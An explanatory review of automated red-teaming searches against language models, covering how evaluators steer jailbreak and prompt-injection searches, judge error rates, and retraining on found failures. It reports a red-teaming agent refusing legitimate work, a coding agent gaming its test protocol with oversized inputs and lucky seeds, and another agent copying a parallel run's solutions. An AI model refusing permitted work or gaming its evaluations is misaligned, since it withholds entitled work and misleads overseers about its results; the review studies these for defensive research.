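Kramár and colleagues warn that it takes a lot of work to build a good environment for a search, meaning the evaluator and everything it runs on. They typically designed an environment, ran a small search and compared the score with other measures that the search was not optimising. They then worked out why those measures lagged behind the score and ran a larger search, which usually exposed new computing bottlenecks.

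Noise was a recurring problem. A probe's error depends partly on the random numbers it starts training from, so a search can appear to make progress by picking lucky runs. The team believes this explains much of the large early improvement in the detector search. The effect grows with the number of candidates. If 2,500 designs were equally good and random noise spread their scores in a bell curve, the best would look about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Averaging four training runs per design would halve that false gain but take four times as much training. The team did train each design several times.

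Retargeting is therefore easy only when a suitable evaluator already exists or is simple to write. Subtracting accuracy from 100% is trivial, but Kramár and colleagues needed a second model and a comparison with Gemini's unrestricted answer to the same request to judge whether a reply was harmful.

### What else had to change

None of the research projects that redirected a search changed only its evaluator. The table lists the other parts that changed and, for each part, a case where it could stay the same.

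| Part | Where it changed | Where it could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Nikoleit and colleagues wrote a starting program that outputs lists of items instead of packing rules | The sums example, where both searches can start from the same prompts |
| Features | Samvelyan and colleagues replaced topic, question word and length with category of harm and style of attack | Searches without an archive, which have no features |
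| Instructions for variation | Samvelyan and colleagues rewrote them to ask for attacks | Nikoleit and colleagues' search, which asked only for a similar program with a better score |
| Access | Kramár and colleagues needed an unreleased version of Gemini | Rainbow Teaming, which needed only the target's replies for both trivia and safety |

Some of these parts contributed a lot. In AutoDAN's tests on Llama 2, for example, the handwritten seed raised the success rate more than either the language model's rewriting or the word-level search did.

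Lack of access to the target model can rule out a goal even when the evaluator is good. For example, an attacker can't run AutoDAN, or most of Claudini's methods, directly against a closed model.

#### When the model refuses

The proposal model can also refuse the task. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, then chooses and runs attacks. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the company's paper, said the agent sometimes refuses legitimate red-teaming work because the model behind it interprets the goal as harmful. For this reason, the company used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both the attacker and the judge in its tests of Meta's Llama Scout.

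Refusals make it harder to retarget a search towards attacks than away from them. A model that refuses to write attacks will usually still help make code faster or a detector more accurate, so it isn't a neutral source of variations. Dreadnode got around the refusals by switching models, though. A search that can switch its proposal model is only as restricted as the most permissive capable model available to it.

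### What the proposal model never writes

A refusal is an extreme case of something that affects every search, which is that the evaluator can select only from what the proposal model writes. Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of producing a certain type of candidate each time, and its samples are independent. The chance that the type appears at least once in $N$ samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

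| Probability per sample | 2,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86.5% | Almost 100% |
| 0.00001 | 2% | 99.995% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

AlphaEvolve usually draws thousands of samples, and FunSearch drew about a million. A search with 2,000 samples will probably find a type of candidate that the model writes once in 1,000 samples, and will almost certainly miss one that it writes once in 100,000. The evaluator can't select a type of candidate that the model never writes, even if it would give that type the top score.

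In an evolutionary search, however, the samples aren't independent, because the evaluator's scores determine which candidates the proposal model varies next. Suppose a small model fails on sums that both involve negative numbers and are written in words. The proposal model introduces a negative number in 1 of every 100 tries and puts the sum into words equally often. It does both in only 1 of every 10,000 tries, so 2,000 independent samples have an 18% chance of success. A search that keeps the first negative sum as a parent can use 1,000 samples for each step, and its chance of completing both is over 99.9%. But it will keep that sum only if the evaluator already scores it better than the other candidates.

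Kramár and colleagues tested whether feedback raised the odds in this way. They gave an attacker model up to ten turns per request and told it after each turn whether the attempt had worked. For comparison, they used the same formula to calculate what repeated first attempts would achieve, given the success rate of first attempts. If 5 of 20 first attempts work on a request, ten independent attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success.

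Over 100 requests, repeating the first attempt did better than learning from feedback, however many turns the attacker had. This was still true after AlphaEvolve improved the attacker's instructions. When the attacker saw examples of successes and failures from other runs, learning from feedback did better, but by a negligible margin. Nearly all of the success in this test came from what the attacker model was already likely to write. Selection did help when AlphaEvolve applied it to the instructions, raising the single-attempt success rate to 26%.

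#### Mixing proposal models

If each model has its own blind spots, using several should cover some of them. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this with a quality-diversity search in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. It compared one model alone, a team of four copies of the same model, and a team of four different models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Within each team, the models shared their best programs after each round. Every set-up made about the same total number of model calls.

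| Set-up | Share of cells filled |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% |
| Four different models | 80.6% |

Adding different models improved coverage, but adding copies of the same model didn't. In the mixed team, 42–48% of the programs a model received from the others went into cells it hadn't filled itself, compared with 9–35% in teams of identical models.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the proposal model. Each program's fitness depended on its battles against opponents that included the other models' best programs, so the mixed team also had a different evaluator. Donaghy and Rastogi tested only Core War, and acknowledge that the result may not carry over to other problems. If it holds for red teaming, a developer who searches for failures with a single proposal model will miss some that another model would have proposed early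 on.

### Direction and reach

The best argument that the goal lies in the evaluator comes from changing one part of the search at a time. Claudini's search looked for better attacks on the same task whichever agent ran it, and Nikoleit and colleagues' local search, which had no language model, still looked for lists of items that Best-Fit packs badly. Changing or removing the proposal model affected how well these searches did but not their goal. Changing the evaluator does change the goal, even when the change is a mistake. For example, a scoring fault in the Gemini attack search made it optimize for something nobody wanted.

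The opposing argument starts with the candidates as they are before any selection. In Yu and colleagues' search against ChatGPT, the best handwritten template already worked almost every time, so the people who wrote the templates had supplied the goal before the evaluator scored anything.

Rainbow Teaming gives a similar answer. If only the judge in its safety search were reversed, so that prompts with safer replies won, the proposal model would still have instructions to write attacks in ten styles for ten categories of harm. The archive would fill up with attacks that don't work, not trivia questions or prompts that make the model more helpful, because the goal of writing attacks is also in the features and the instructions.

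The two arguments are compatible because the evaluator only ranks the candidates that the rest of the search produces. Reversing the ranking is enough to retarget a search if the proposal model readily writes candidates at both ends of the scale, as it does with prompts for doing sums. If the model writes candidates at only one end, retargeting the search also requires changing the seeds, the instructions or the model.

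A direct test would run two searches with opposite evaluators but the same seeds, proposal model and budget, and with instructions that mention neither goal. The Gemini project comes close, but its two searches used different kinds of candidates and different seeds, so it can't isolate the evaluator's effect.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A search that can look for either successes or failures seems to be a small demonstration of this.

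Retargeting an evolutionary loop supports the orthogonality thesis in a limited way. The thesis is about what is possible, and the loop is a real system whose skill at searching doesn't determine what it searches for. But the loop doesn't have a final goal in Bostrom's sense. Its goal belongs to whoever wrote the evaluator, and the loop can't consider whether that goal is worth pursuing. It therefore doesn't test a common objection to the thesis, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to see which goals are worth having.

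The range of goals is also narrower than "almost any", because a computer must be able to score or rank results against the goal. Goal and skill are separate here because engineers put the evaluator in its own function. In a trained network the two may develop together, as they have in Stockfish, and it might then be impossible to replace one without damaging the other.

Refusals aren't clear evidence against the thesis, even though a capable model sometimes declines to help with an attack because the goal is harmful. Developers train models to refuse, and Dreadnode found another capable model that would do the work. If the thesis is true, we would expect roughly this kind of difference in which goals capable models will serve. However, the two models only show how companies train their models, so they can't tell us whether the thesis holds for every possible mind.

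## What happens when the evaluator's score departs from what was meant?

A search for failures also finds mistakes in its evaluator, because selection depends only on the score. If one prompt makes the target misbehave and another gets a harmless reply that the judge mistakes for a failure, both can receive the same score and become parents. Raising a score in a way the evaluator's designer didn't intend is known as *reward hacking*, and it can happen without any intent to exploit the evaluator.

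Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish what researchers mean to measure from what they do measure. For a request $P$ and a reply $R$, an ideal criterion $s(R;P)$ equals 1 if the reply is the kind of failure the researchers care about, and 0 otherwise. The judge $J(R;P)$ is an attempt to compute $s$. Researchers want to draw conclusions about $s$, but the search can use only $J$.

### When errors outnumber real failures

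Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, of which 1% truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly passes 2% of everything else. It therefore passes 90 of the 100 real successes and 198 of the 9,900 other candidates. Of the 288 that pass, only 31% are real successes, even though the judge classifies 98% of candidates correctly.

The trouble arises because real successes are rare. In the table, the judge stays the same and only the share of candidates that truly succeed varies.

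| Candidates that truly succeed | Share of passing candidates that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

A judge that works well against a weak model may be close to useless against a well-defended one, without having changed at all.

Further rounds of evolution can lower the share of real successes if false ones, which the judge wrongly accepts, are easier to reproduce. Suppose a variation on a real success works 30% of the time, while a variation on a false success produces another false success 60% of the time. If each of the 288 has one offspring, the next round has 27 real successes and about 119 false ones, so the real share drops from 31% to 19%.

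A second judge with the same error rates could filter the original 288. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it passes 81 of the 90 real successes and about 4 of the 198 false ones, so about 95% of what remains is real. The two judges together have then rejected 19 of the 100 real successes. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same 288 and filters out nothing. If it repeats half of the first judge's false passes and still passes 81 real successes, 45% of what remains is real.

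### Gaps that searches have found

Kramár and colleagues ran into reward hacking in early runs of their AlphaEvolve search for better adversarial prompts against Gemini. Their metric counted a missing reply as a success, so the search sometimes drifted towards inputs that stopped the server from responding. Those inputs gave no evidence of whether Gemini would help with a cyberattack. Changing the metric to count a missing reply as a failure mitigated the problem. They also report that surprises of this kind were common, so fixing one flaw in the metric gives little assurance about the next run.

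Two of the coding agents in *Claudini* also improved their scores in unintended ways. One, Claude Opus 4.6, was developing attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Its development score came from a single harmful request, which kept experiments fast. After about 95 versions, the agent had run out of real improvements and began to game the test protocol. It used inputs longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each attack from the best answer of the previous one. The development loss fell sharply, but these tricks didn't work on held-out requests.

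The development loss was a poor guide to performance on other requests, even when nothing was exploiting it. The table compares the losses (lower is better) of three published methods with those of the best version from each of two agent runs, on the development request and on 40 others.

| Method | Development loss | Held-out loss | Held-out success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
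| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The published methods did better on the request used for development than on the rest. The agent's success rates are probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked each run's best version by its success on the same 40 requests used to calculate those rates.

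On the random-token task, the other agent, GPT-5.5, found within eight attempts that the 15-token input had room for the ten target tokens, so its program could start from an input that already contained them. This shortcut broke no rule and passed the held-out test, with a loss of 0.04 on new sequences, compared with 0.24 for the best version without it. Testing on new sequences couldn't expose the shortcut because it works on any sequence.

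A different task did expose the shortcut. When the researchers tried the agents' methods on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, the version with the shortcut did worse than the best tuned older method, which succeeded 82% of the time. GPT-5.5's best version without the shortcut succeeded 92% of the time. The researchers told the agent to drop the shortcut because it wasn't a new attack algorithm, which is what they wanted.

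In its run without the library of earlier methods, GPT-5.5 found a Claude run using the same graphics cards, read that run's solutions and tried to build on them. A good score obtained this way would not have measured what GPT-5.5 could do on its own. The researchers stopped the run and resumed from an earlier point.

The evaluator's score can also depart from human judgment without any obvious trick. In the cybersecurity version of Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues filled an archive of 100 prompts for each of four targets. The automatic evaluation classified every stored prompt as a success, but human experts disagreed.

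| Target | Automatic success rate | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

The perfect automatic score means little, because the search had used the same kind of judge to decide what to store. That judge combined two models, Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B Instruct, which are also the two targets with the lowest human scores. Perhaps these models too often classify their own replies as malicious. But they are also the two largest targets, and the experts checked only one run, so the pattern could have another cause.

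### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

Rainbow Teaming's safety judge compares pairs of replies, partly because a search can't improve past the top of a fixed scale. Samvelyan and colleagues also chose comparison because earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one. This agreement matters more in a search, which can exploit the evaluator's errors.

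The researchers tested the design on Llama 2-chat 7B by replacing the comparison with a score, the probability Llama Guard assigned to "unsafe". The score-based search produced prompts that did better than those from the comparison-based search when Llama Guard graded them, but worse when GPT-4 did. The researchers also judged its prompts to be of lower quality. Its scores soon reached the top of the scale, after which it rarely replaced a stored prompt, whereas the comparison-based search kept making replacements.

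Samvelyan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, which is consistent with a gain that appears only under the evaluator being optimised. However, the experiment changed the model as well as the method of evaluation. A general model with 70 billion parameters made the comparisons and a specialised classifier gave the scores, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference. A cleaner test would use the same model for both.

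### How often are judges wrong?

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight evaluators to the same set of replies from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct under attack by GCG. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks. The table shows four of the evaluators, with the last column calculated from the paper's counts.

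| Evaluator | Successes missed (of 48) | Other replies wrongly passed (of 992) | Share of passes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |

Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the successes and wrongly counted 2% of the other replies as successes, so the judge in the calculation above is realistic. Of the replies Llama Guard counted as successes, 69% were real, compared with 31% in the calculation, because real successes made up 4.6% of all replies instead of 1%.

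Some of these disagreements are mistakes. OpenAI Moderation reads only the reply, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Others come from different ideas of harm. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which two evaluators flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. The labels reflect one annotator's criterion, and the researchers present them as a reference point rather than the truth.

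A much larger check had worse results. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had classified as harmful. The replies came from four open models under five kinds of attack, on 100 requests from HarmBench. The labellers judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. They weren't especially strict, since they counted partial compliance as harmful and didn't require the information to work.

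The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies from every pairing of model and attack. Their average accuracy was in the 50–60% range, and guessing would score 50%. The "coin flip" in the paper's title refers to this result, which exaggerates how bad the judges are in ordinary use. StrongREJECT had already rated every reply in the test as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals and overrepresented harmless replies that look harmful to a judge. The test is still relevant to a search, because the candidates that reach the archive have passed this kind of filter.

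The study also shows how much the judges' errors overlap. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that the other three judges all got wrong, whereas it would have stayed about the same if errors were independent. For some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding judges to a panel may leave its accuracy well below the 95% in the idealised calculation.

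Judges agree more closely with human raters when success is narrowly defined, because it is easier to settle whether an agent carried out an instruction than whether a paragraph is harmful. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AI agents, counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully complied with it. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Even in one of the more ambiguous conditions, kappa was 0.87 between the judge and the human raters, and 0.80 among the three human raters. Wan and colleagues found kappas ranging from 0.21 to 0.81 between their evaluators and their annotator.

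### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Recruiting more patients wouldn't make those rates comparable. A perfectly precise criterion can still fail the second condition, such as one that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

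Red-teaming papers often don't state what counts as harm. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator.

The choice of evaluator changed one of their conclusions. According to the human labels, GCG succeeded about equally often on the two models, 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3. With OpenAI Moderation as the evaluator, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, which made Llama-3 look significantly more vulnerable. With the HarmBench classifier, they were 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama-2 look more vulnerable, though that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Another judge graded replies from 1 to 5, and the measured attack success rate was 4.6% when a 3 was enough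 but 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

Large differences between attacks still appeared under every evaluator. An attack that edits the model's internals to suppress refusals scored 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG, depending on the evaluator. Readers can probably trust a gap that large whichever evaluator is used, but a gap of three points is doubtful.

Allowing more attempts also increases the effect of judge error. Suppose a model never fails, but a judge wrongly marks 2% of its replies as successful attacks. A researcher who allows 50 attempts per request, and counts the request as broken if any attempt is marked successful, will report a success rate of about 64%. Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to this error because it tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks,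 but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

That correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of passes that are real. In the example with 10,000 candidates, it turns the reported 2.88% into 0.9%, slightly below the true 1% because it ignores the successes the judge missed. A fuller correction is possible if the judge catches a known share $a$ of real successes and wrongly passes a known share $b$ of everything else. The reported rate $r$ and the true rate $\pi$ are then related by

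$$r = a\pi + b(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{r-b}{a-b}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.02$, a reported success rate of 2.88% implies a true rate of 1%. If $b$ is really 0.025, the same reported rate implies only 0.43%. When real successes are rare, the estimate depends heavily on $b$, which researchers seldom know well. $b$ also changes with the model and the attack, so they would have to measure it separately for each comparison.

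### Which remedies work?

A held-out evaluator, which plays no part in selection, catches errors peculiar to the search's own judge, as GPT-4 did for Llama Guard in the Rainbow Teaming experiment. It can't catch errors that both evaluators make, and language-model judges evidently have many in common. A judge is better paired with an evaluator that works differently, such as a person or a program that checks whether something actually happened. In Claudini's prompt-injection test, for example, an attack succeeded only if the model printed one particular word. A check like this covers only failures that someone can define that precisely.

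Human checks are practical if people read only what the judge has passed. In the worked example, that means 288 candidates instead of 10,000, and a random 100 of those would usually be enough to estimate the share that are real successes to within about ten percentage points. This check misses the ten real successes the judge rejected. Finding those means reading a sample of the rejects, where about one in a thousand is a real success.

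People aren't a perfect standard either. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red teaming, lists fatigue, bias and differences in expertise as reasons human ratings vary, and notes that panels often disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues add that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Specialists probably need to check cybersecurity results, as they did for Samvelyan and colleagues.

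Repeated sampling can help or harm, depending on how researchers count passes. Taking the best of many attempts accumulates false passes, as Best-of-N shows. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several passes for the same request before calling it broken, which makes a false verdict less likely. If each pass has a 22% chance of being real and the chances are independent, ten passes give a 92% chance that at least one is real. The chances often won't be independent, however, because a judge that mistakes a certain kind of parody for misinformation will do so all ten times.

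The same paper offers a benchmark of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, averaging 70% accuracy. The resulting scores are more trustworthy but cover fewer requests, and a model's worst failures may be on those left out. The researchers chose the 41 requests based on how accurately judges had handled them, so accuracy on new replies could be lower.

Metrics that the search doesn't optimise are the most general safeguard, because nobody has to guess the exploit in advance. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking several, and a score that rises while the others don't is a reason to stop and read the candidates. How different the metric must be depends on the exploit. New requests were enough to expose the agent that gamed Claudini's test protocol, but exposing the shortcut took a new task and a new model. Each time researchers choose a version because it did well on a held-out test,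 that test becomes part of the selection, and they need a new one to measure how good the chosen version is.

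## Can the failures found be used to strengthen the model?

A developer can turn an archive of failures into training data. The usual cycle is to search for inputs that make the model fail, write a correct response to each, train the model on these pairs, and search again. The correct response to a sum is the right answer, and the correct response to a jailbreak is usually a refusal. The second search is necessary because the archive contains only failures found before the training.

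### One round with Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the cycle once in 2024, with Llama 2-chat 7B as the target. They built 15 archives of 100 prompts each, using 12 for training and three for testing. The larger Llama 2-chat 70B, given a handwritten system prompt, wrote a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the 7B model, training it a little further on these prompts and refusals.

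| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success rate of PAIR, a different attack | 14% | 0% |
| Success rate of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
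| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The training did not fully fix the model. Only one of the 300 held-out prompts (0.3%) worked on the retrained model, but when the researchers reran the whole search on it, they still found working prompts for 39% of the combinations of harm and attack style.

The training did little or no damage to the model's general ability, judging by the two exam scores. Helpfulness, as scored by a model that predicts human ratings, fell only slightly. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute that drop to training only on attacks, and think mixing in ordinary requests would probably prevent it. But when every training example ends in a refusal, the obvious risk is that the model will refuse harmless requests too, and an average helpfulness score doesn't directly count those refusals. A search for wrongly refused requests, such as EvoRefuse, would be a better test.

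### Why a fresh search finds more

The test and training archives came from the same kind of search, against the same model, with the same proposal model and ten attack styles, so the held-out prompts were new in wording but probably not in kind. Suppose a search for sums that a small model gets wrong mostly finds sums with carrying. Training on 1,200 of them might teach the model to carry, and its error rate on another 300 would fall to almost zero. Sums with carrying would then no longer score well in a new search, which would instead keep sums the model still gets wrong, such as those with negative numbers.

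The two success rates also count different things. The fixed test tries each old prompt on the new model, whereas the search makes an average of at least 320 attempts per cell and keeps the most successful. If every attempt had an independent 0.15% chance of working, the search would break about 38% of the cells, because

$$1 - (1 - 0.0015)^{320} \approx 0.38$$

By the same formula, a 0.8% chance of success per attempt is enough to break 92% of cells. A model can therefore resist nearly every individual prompt while a search still finds successful attacks in a large share of cells. This shows that 0.3% and 39% can both be correct, but the per-attempt figures aren't estimates of Llama 2's real failure rates, because the search builds on its earlier successes and some cells are much harder than others.

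The fixed test shows a developer whether prompts already in circulation still work. The renewed search gives a much better estimate of how often an attacker who can keep trying would succeed, though even 39% is only what one search found with one proposal model and a fixed list of styles. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates against fixed or weak attacks. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

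Samvelyan and colleagues expected that more rounds of searching and training would make the model more robust still, but they reported only one.

### What developers do

Meta's use of Rainbow Teaming on Llama 3 was an early example. Meta describes its red teaming of Llama 3.1 as "both human and AI-enabled". Since then, developers have described searches aimed increasingly at agents rather than chatbots.

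OpenAI built a faster version of the cycle for the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. The main danger is prompt injection from the pages the agent opens. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes automated red teaming that uses reinforcement learning, so the search improves the attacking model itself, as in Wang and colleagues' work. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker and prioritizes the attacks that still work.

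In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained agent after its automated search found a new class of prompt injections, TechInformed reports. The company doesn't expect the cycle to end. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). These are OpenAI's own accounts, and they don't establish how much safer each round of retraining makes the agent.

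Two projects from March 2026 automate other parts of the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes away safety failures with little human help. It reports lower failure rates on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one family of jailbreaks. Anthropic also published abstractive red-teaming, a method that searches for categories of user queries that make a model act out of character. A category is more useful than a single prompt for the second and third steps of the cycle, because a developer can write as many training examples from it as they need. Both are research projects, and A3 came from a fellowship programme, so neither is evidence of how Anthropic trains its released models.

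### Attackers and defenders that improve in turn

In co-evolution, the attacker and the defender both keep improving in response to each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple form of this in Core War, the programming game that Donaghy and Rastogi later used to compare teams of proposal models.

Core War programs share one memory, which holds both code and data. A program can win by overwriting an opponent's code with an instruction that crashes it, so every program is both an attacker and a defender. Each time step of a battle between $N$ programs is worth an equal share of $N$ points, which the programs still running split equally. If two programs fight for 100 steps and one crashes after 40, the loser gets 0.4 points and the survivor gets 1.6.

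Digital Red Queen starts with one program, $w_0$. In round $t$, it searches for a new program that does as well as possible in battles with all the earlier winners:

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\, \{w_0, \dots, w_{t-1}\})\big]$$

The expectation is an average over random starting conditions. Earlier winners and the scoring code stay the same, but what counts as a good program changes because each round adds one opponent to the list.

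Each round uses MAP-Elites to search for programs, with GPT-4.1 mini proposing candidates. The archive is a grid that sorts programs by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

#### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, each evolving programs against one of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or drew, but the average evolved program won or drew against only 27.9% of them. Each was specialized to beat its own opponent, and a model that resists only the attacks in its training data has the same problem.

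They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting programs and tested the winners against 317 human programs. Winners from later rounds could beat or draw with a larger share of the human programs. This happened even when each new program faced only the latest winner, so a changing opponent was enough to produce some generality. One program, which the paper presents as a strong example, beat or drew with 84.5% of the human programs.

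Co-evolution can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Runs had 77% fewer cycles when each new program faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the last one. If language models behave similarly, a developer who trains only on the latest attacks may bring back weaknesses that earlier training had fixed, and should keep old failures in the training data. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the method to red-team real systems, but their evidence comes entirely from Core War, where the attacker and the defender are the same kind of program and it is always clear which one won.

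#### Separate searches for failures and fixes

*Generative Adversarial Loops* (Oj, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate search for each side. It studies shortcuts that make AI models cheaper to run. One compresses the KV cache, the record a language model keeps of the text it has already processed. Another, context extension, lets a model handle longer texts than it was built for. A shortcut fails when a model using it gets something wrong that the full model gets right.

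| | Search for failures | Search for fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Usually a program that writes test questions | The code of the shortcut |
| Evaluator | How far the shortcut falls behind the full model | Performance on all the tests collected so far |
| What proposes changes | GEPA, an evolutionary method in which a language model reflects on earlier failures | Coding agents |

The search for failures accepts a test $b$ against the current shortcut $A$ only if it meets two conditions:

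$$E(\text{full}, b) > \tau_0 \quad\text{and}\quad E(\text{full}, b) - E(A, b) > \tau$$

Here $E$ is the expected score on the test, and $\tau_0$ and $\tau$ are thresholds that the researchers choose. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, a test qualifies if the full model scores 0.95 and the shortcut scores 0.25. A test on which they score 0.30 and 0 doesn't qualify, because the full model can't do it either. The first condition excludes such tests, just as regret in MADRID's search for football situations gave no reward to hopeless positions.

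Oj and colleagues completed two rounds for each of two shortcuts. For KV-cache compression, the target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its cache compressed to a quarter of its original size. RULER is an established set of tests for long texts.

| Method | Round 1 tests | Round 2 tests | RULER average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.881 |
| Compactor (the original shortcut) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.750 |
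| First fix | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.768 |
| Second fix | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.758 |

In round 1, the search hid the relevant entry among many similar ones in the middle of a long text, and Compactor threw it away. The first fix reserved some space for every part of the text, which solved most of the round 1 tests. But it did worse than Compactor on the round 2 tests, partly because the search chose those tests for being hard for the first fix, not for Compactor. The second fix did well on both sets.

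The second fix's score of 1.00 has the same limitation as Rainbow Teaming's 0.3%. The agent developed the fix on the round 2 tests, and nobody ran a third search. For context extension, the average score on the two sets of adversarial tests similarly rose from 0.20 to 0.90. The gains on established benchmarks are reassuring but small. The second compression fix beat Compactor by 0.77 percentage points on RULER but did slightly worse than the first fix.

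Oj and colleagues point out that a model can accept only finitely many inputs, so the loop must eventually reach a perfect method if one exists and the search for fixes never fails. This guarantee doesn't help in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible inputs of just 100 tokens, and the loop adds only a handful of tests per round.

Their figures for the cost of finding a failure are more useful. With a light model, GPT Luna, the search cost an average of $0.20 to make another compression method, FastKVZip, fall 0.5 behind the full model. Breaking the original context-extension method cost less than a cent. Light models were also better at finding failures than larger ones from the same companies, which surprised the researchers. They propose using the cost of a failure as a "cost certificate" of robustness. This is a sensible way to compare two methods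 under the same search, but a better search could break either one for less, so a real attacker might not have to pay as much.

### Searching for a better way to train

Rainbow Teaming's researchers chose the training method themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for one. (ELFuzz's lead author is a different Chen.) The study covers ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

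This is also a propose-and-score agent loop, like the one Claudini used. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on one failure in parallel. Each reads the earlier results and a literature survey, writes a program that trains a small open model for about 30 minutes, and receives a score. The agents share their code and a leaderboard, and continue until progress stops, for at most 48 hours. A monitor rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.

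For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator measures how much of the distance to a perfect score the training has closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fraction closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is 0. This makes it harder to score well by fixing one narrow version of a failure. When the researchers had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

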